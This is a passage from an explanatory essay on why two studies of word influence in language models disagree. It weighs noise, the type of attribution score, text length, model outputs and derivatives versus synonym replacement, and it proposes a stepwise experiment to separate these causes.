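Noise is an established cause of the gap, because only the word-replacement scores depend on randomly sampled answers. If the reliability of those scores were as low as 0.2, noise would explain the entire gap, but nobody has measured their reliability.

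The kind of score is also known to cause differences. In the comparison of 16 models, the correlation between two models fell from 0.77 to 0.48 when the researchers used gradient times input instead of attention on the same models and documents. Scores can disagree even within one model. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, measured how much the probability of the next token fell when they removed one earlier token's contribution from the model's final calculation. In a small OPT model, this drop correlated only weakly with attention weights and with gradient lengths.

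A short text makes a correlation less certain but doesn't lower it on average. Maiorca and colleagues averaged over hundreds of long documents, but if the other study used only the clinical note, its average of 0.15 could be unusually low or high for that reason alone.

The role of the output is less clear. All 67 models learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, and the theorem leads us to expect similar influence where their predictions are similar. But the clinical note contains no question or instruction, so a chat model may respond with advice, while SmolLM may continue the note and MagicPrompt may turn it into a description of an image. Models that write such different things might well react to different words. If this conjecture were right, MagicPrompt's ranking should differ most from those of the other models, but it was among the closest.

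Averaging over outputs may help too. A token's marginal attention combines hundreds of heads and all later positions, so a model's peculiarities at any one position have little effect. The close match between the consensus results and the formula shows that averaging over models removes individual deviations. It is a guess that averaging over positions does the same, since the study doesn't report how well models agree about each token's influence on a single prediction.

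The last difference is the size of the change to the input. A derivative describes how the output responds when an embedding moves a tiny distance, while replacing "edema" with "swelling" moves it all the way to another word. Suppose that in each of two models, the embeddings of these words are a distance of 1 apart, and the derivative at "edema" in the direction of "swelling" is 0.5. In model A the output keeps changing at that rate, so the replacement changes it by 0.5. In model B the output stops changing after a tenth of the way, so the replacement changes it by only 0.05.

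A close substitute also keeps most of a word's meaning. The word "edema" may be essential to a model's answer and still score near zero, because "swelling" works just as well. Marginal influence covers movement in every direction, including directions that change the meaning, so the same word could score highly on that measure.

Similar predictions limit how much the effect of replacing a word can differ between two models. If the models' logits are within $\delta$ of each other both before and after the replacement, the effects differ by at most $2\delta$. But this constrains the ranking only when the effects are large compared with $\delta$. Replacing a word with a synonym often has a small effect, so two models with very similar predictions could still rank the words in quite different orders. Derivatives and replacements can give different rankings, but how much this contributed to the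 low correlations is unknown.

An experiment could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Using the clinical note and the two models that both studies included, researchers could first measure marginal influence over the whole text, then influence on one fixed answer. They could then replace words while keeping that answer fixed, and finally let the models write new answers. The step where the correlation drops would show which difference matters most.
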